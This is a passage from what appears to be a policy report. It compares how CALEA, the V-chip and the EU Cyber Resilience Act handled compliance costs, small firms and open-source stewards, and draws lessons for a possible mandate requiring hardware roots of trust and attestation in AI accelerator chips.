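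### Small firms and open-source projects

Small companies have to meet the same security requirements as large ones, but the CRA makes proving compliance somewhat easier. Assessment fees must be lower for small and medium-sized firms. Small firms and microenterprises can use a simplified form for their technical documents. Authorities also can't fine them for missing the deadline for an early warning about an incident or exploited flaw. Governments may also help with testing and training.

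A chip startup can easily be too large for some of this help. The EU defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover or assets. If the small vendor in the earlier example earns its $75 million from one chip over 25 months, its revenue is $36 million a year, which makes it at least medium-sized. A medium-sized firm would get lower fees but not the simplified form or the relief from fines.

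Fines for breaking the main security requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage exceeds €15 million only for companies with more than €600 million in turnover, so the maximum for this vendor is €15 million, more than 40% of its annual turnover. Authorities must take a company's size into account when they set the fine.

The CRA's rules for open source are lighter. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, but doesn't sell it, is an "open-source software steward". It must document a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that it helps develop the software. It can't be fined under the CRA. lowRISC and CHIPS Alliance would probably be stewards of the firmware they maintain for OpenTitan and Caliptra.

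A company that sells open-source software in Class I or II may carry out its own assessment if it publishes the technical documentation. This probably wouldn't help a company that manufactures an accelerator from open RTL, because the provision covers software and the product is a chip. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it becomes responsible as a manufacturer, at least for the part affected. This is consistent with the earlier argument for holding the seller of a modified open design responsible. A university that keeps its test chips in the laboratory has no duties under the CRA because it doesn't supply them to anyone.

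### What kept the costs down

| | CALEA | V-chip | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a settled standard before the deadline? | No, the parties still disagreed seven months before | Yes, based on one already in use | Only in part, a year before |
| Public money | About $450 million by 2004 | None for makers | Help with testing and training |
| Could companies judge their own compliance? | Yes | Yes | Often, but in Class I only with a suitable standard |
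| Could makers copy the function? | Carriers with the same switches could use the same software | Yes, almost exactly | Processes and shared blocks, but not whole designs |

A settled standard seems to have mattered most. CALEA had by far the most public money but was the slowest, because the FBI was paying for a function that it and the industry hadn't agreed on. The V-chip had no such funding, but manufacturers knew what to build almost 16 months before the first deadline. Three laws are too few to prove this, especially as the V-chip was also a much simpler function. Still, a chip mandate could run into the same problem as the CRA, whose standards are unfinished. A regulator could avoid this by starting the compliance period when it publishes the standard, instead of when the law passes.

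Public money helps only if companies can use what it buys. The FBI's purchase of software from switch manufacturers made sense in principle, because many carriers could use each licence. The same approach would suit a shared root of trust, provided the government also made sure that vendors installed and enabled it.

Self-assessment saves the fee and, more importantly, the wait. But it works best when buyers notice a failure, as parents would if a V-chip didn't block anything. A data centre operator might never notice that its accelerators' attestations were worthless, or might prefer them to be. The regulator would therefore need to buy and test some chips itself. It should start with a register of vendors and designs, because CALEA's auditors couldn't calculate a compliance rate without a list of carriers.

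A root-of-trust mandate could resemble the V-chip if the regulator chose an existing attestation format and vendors shared a hardware block such as Caliptra. A mandate for enforcement hardware would be more like CALEA, because it would serve the government more than the buyer, no agreed standard exists for licence counters or shut-off circuits, and each architecture would need its own version.
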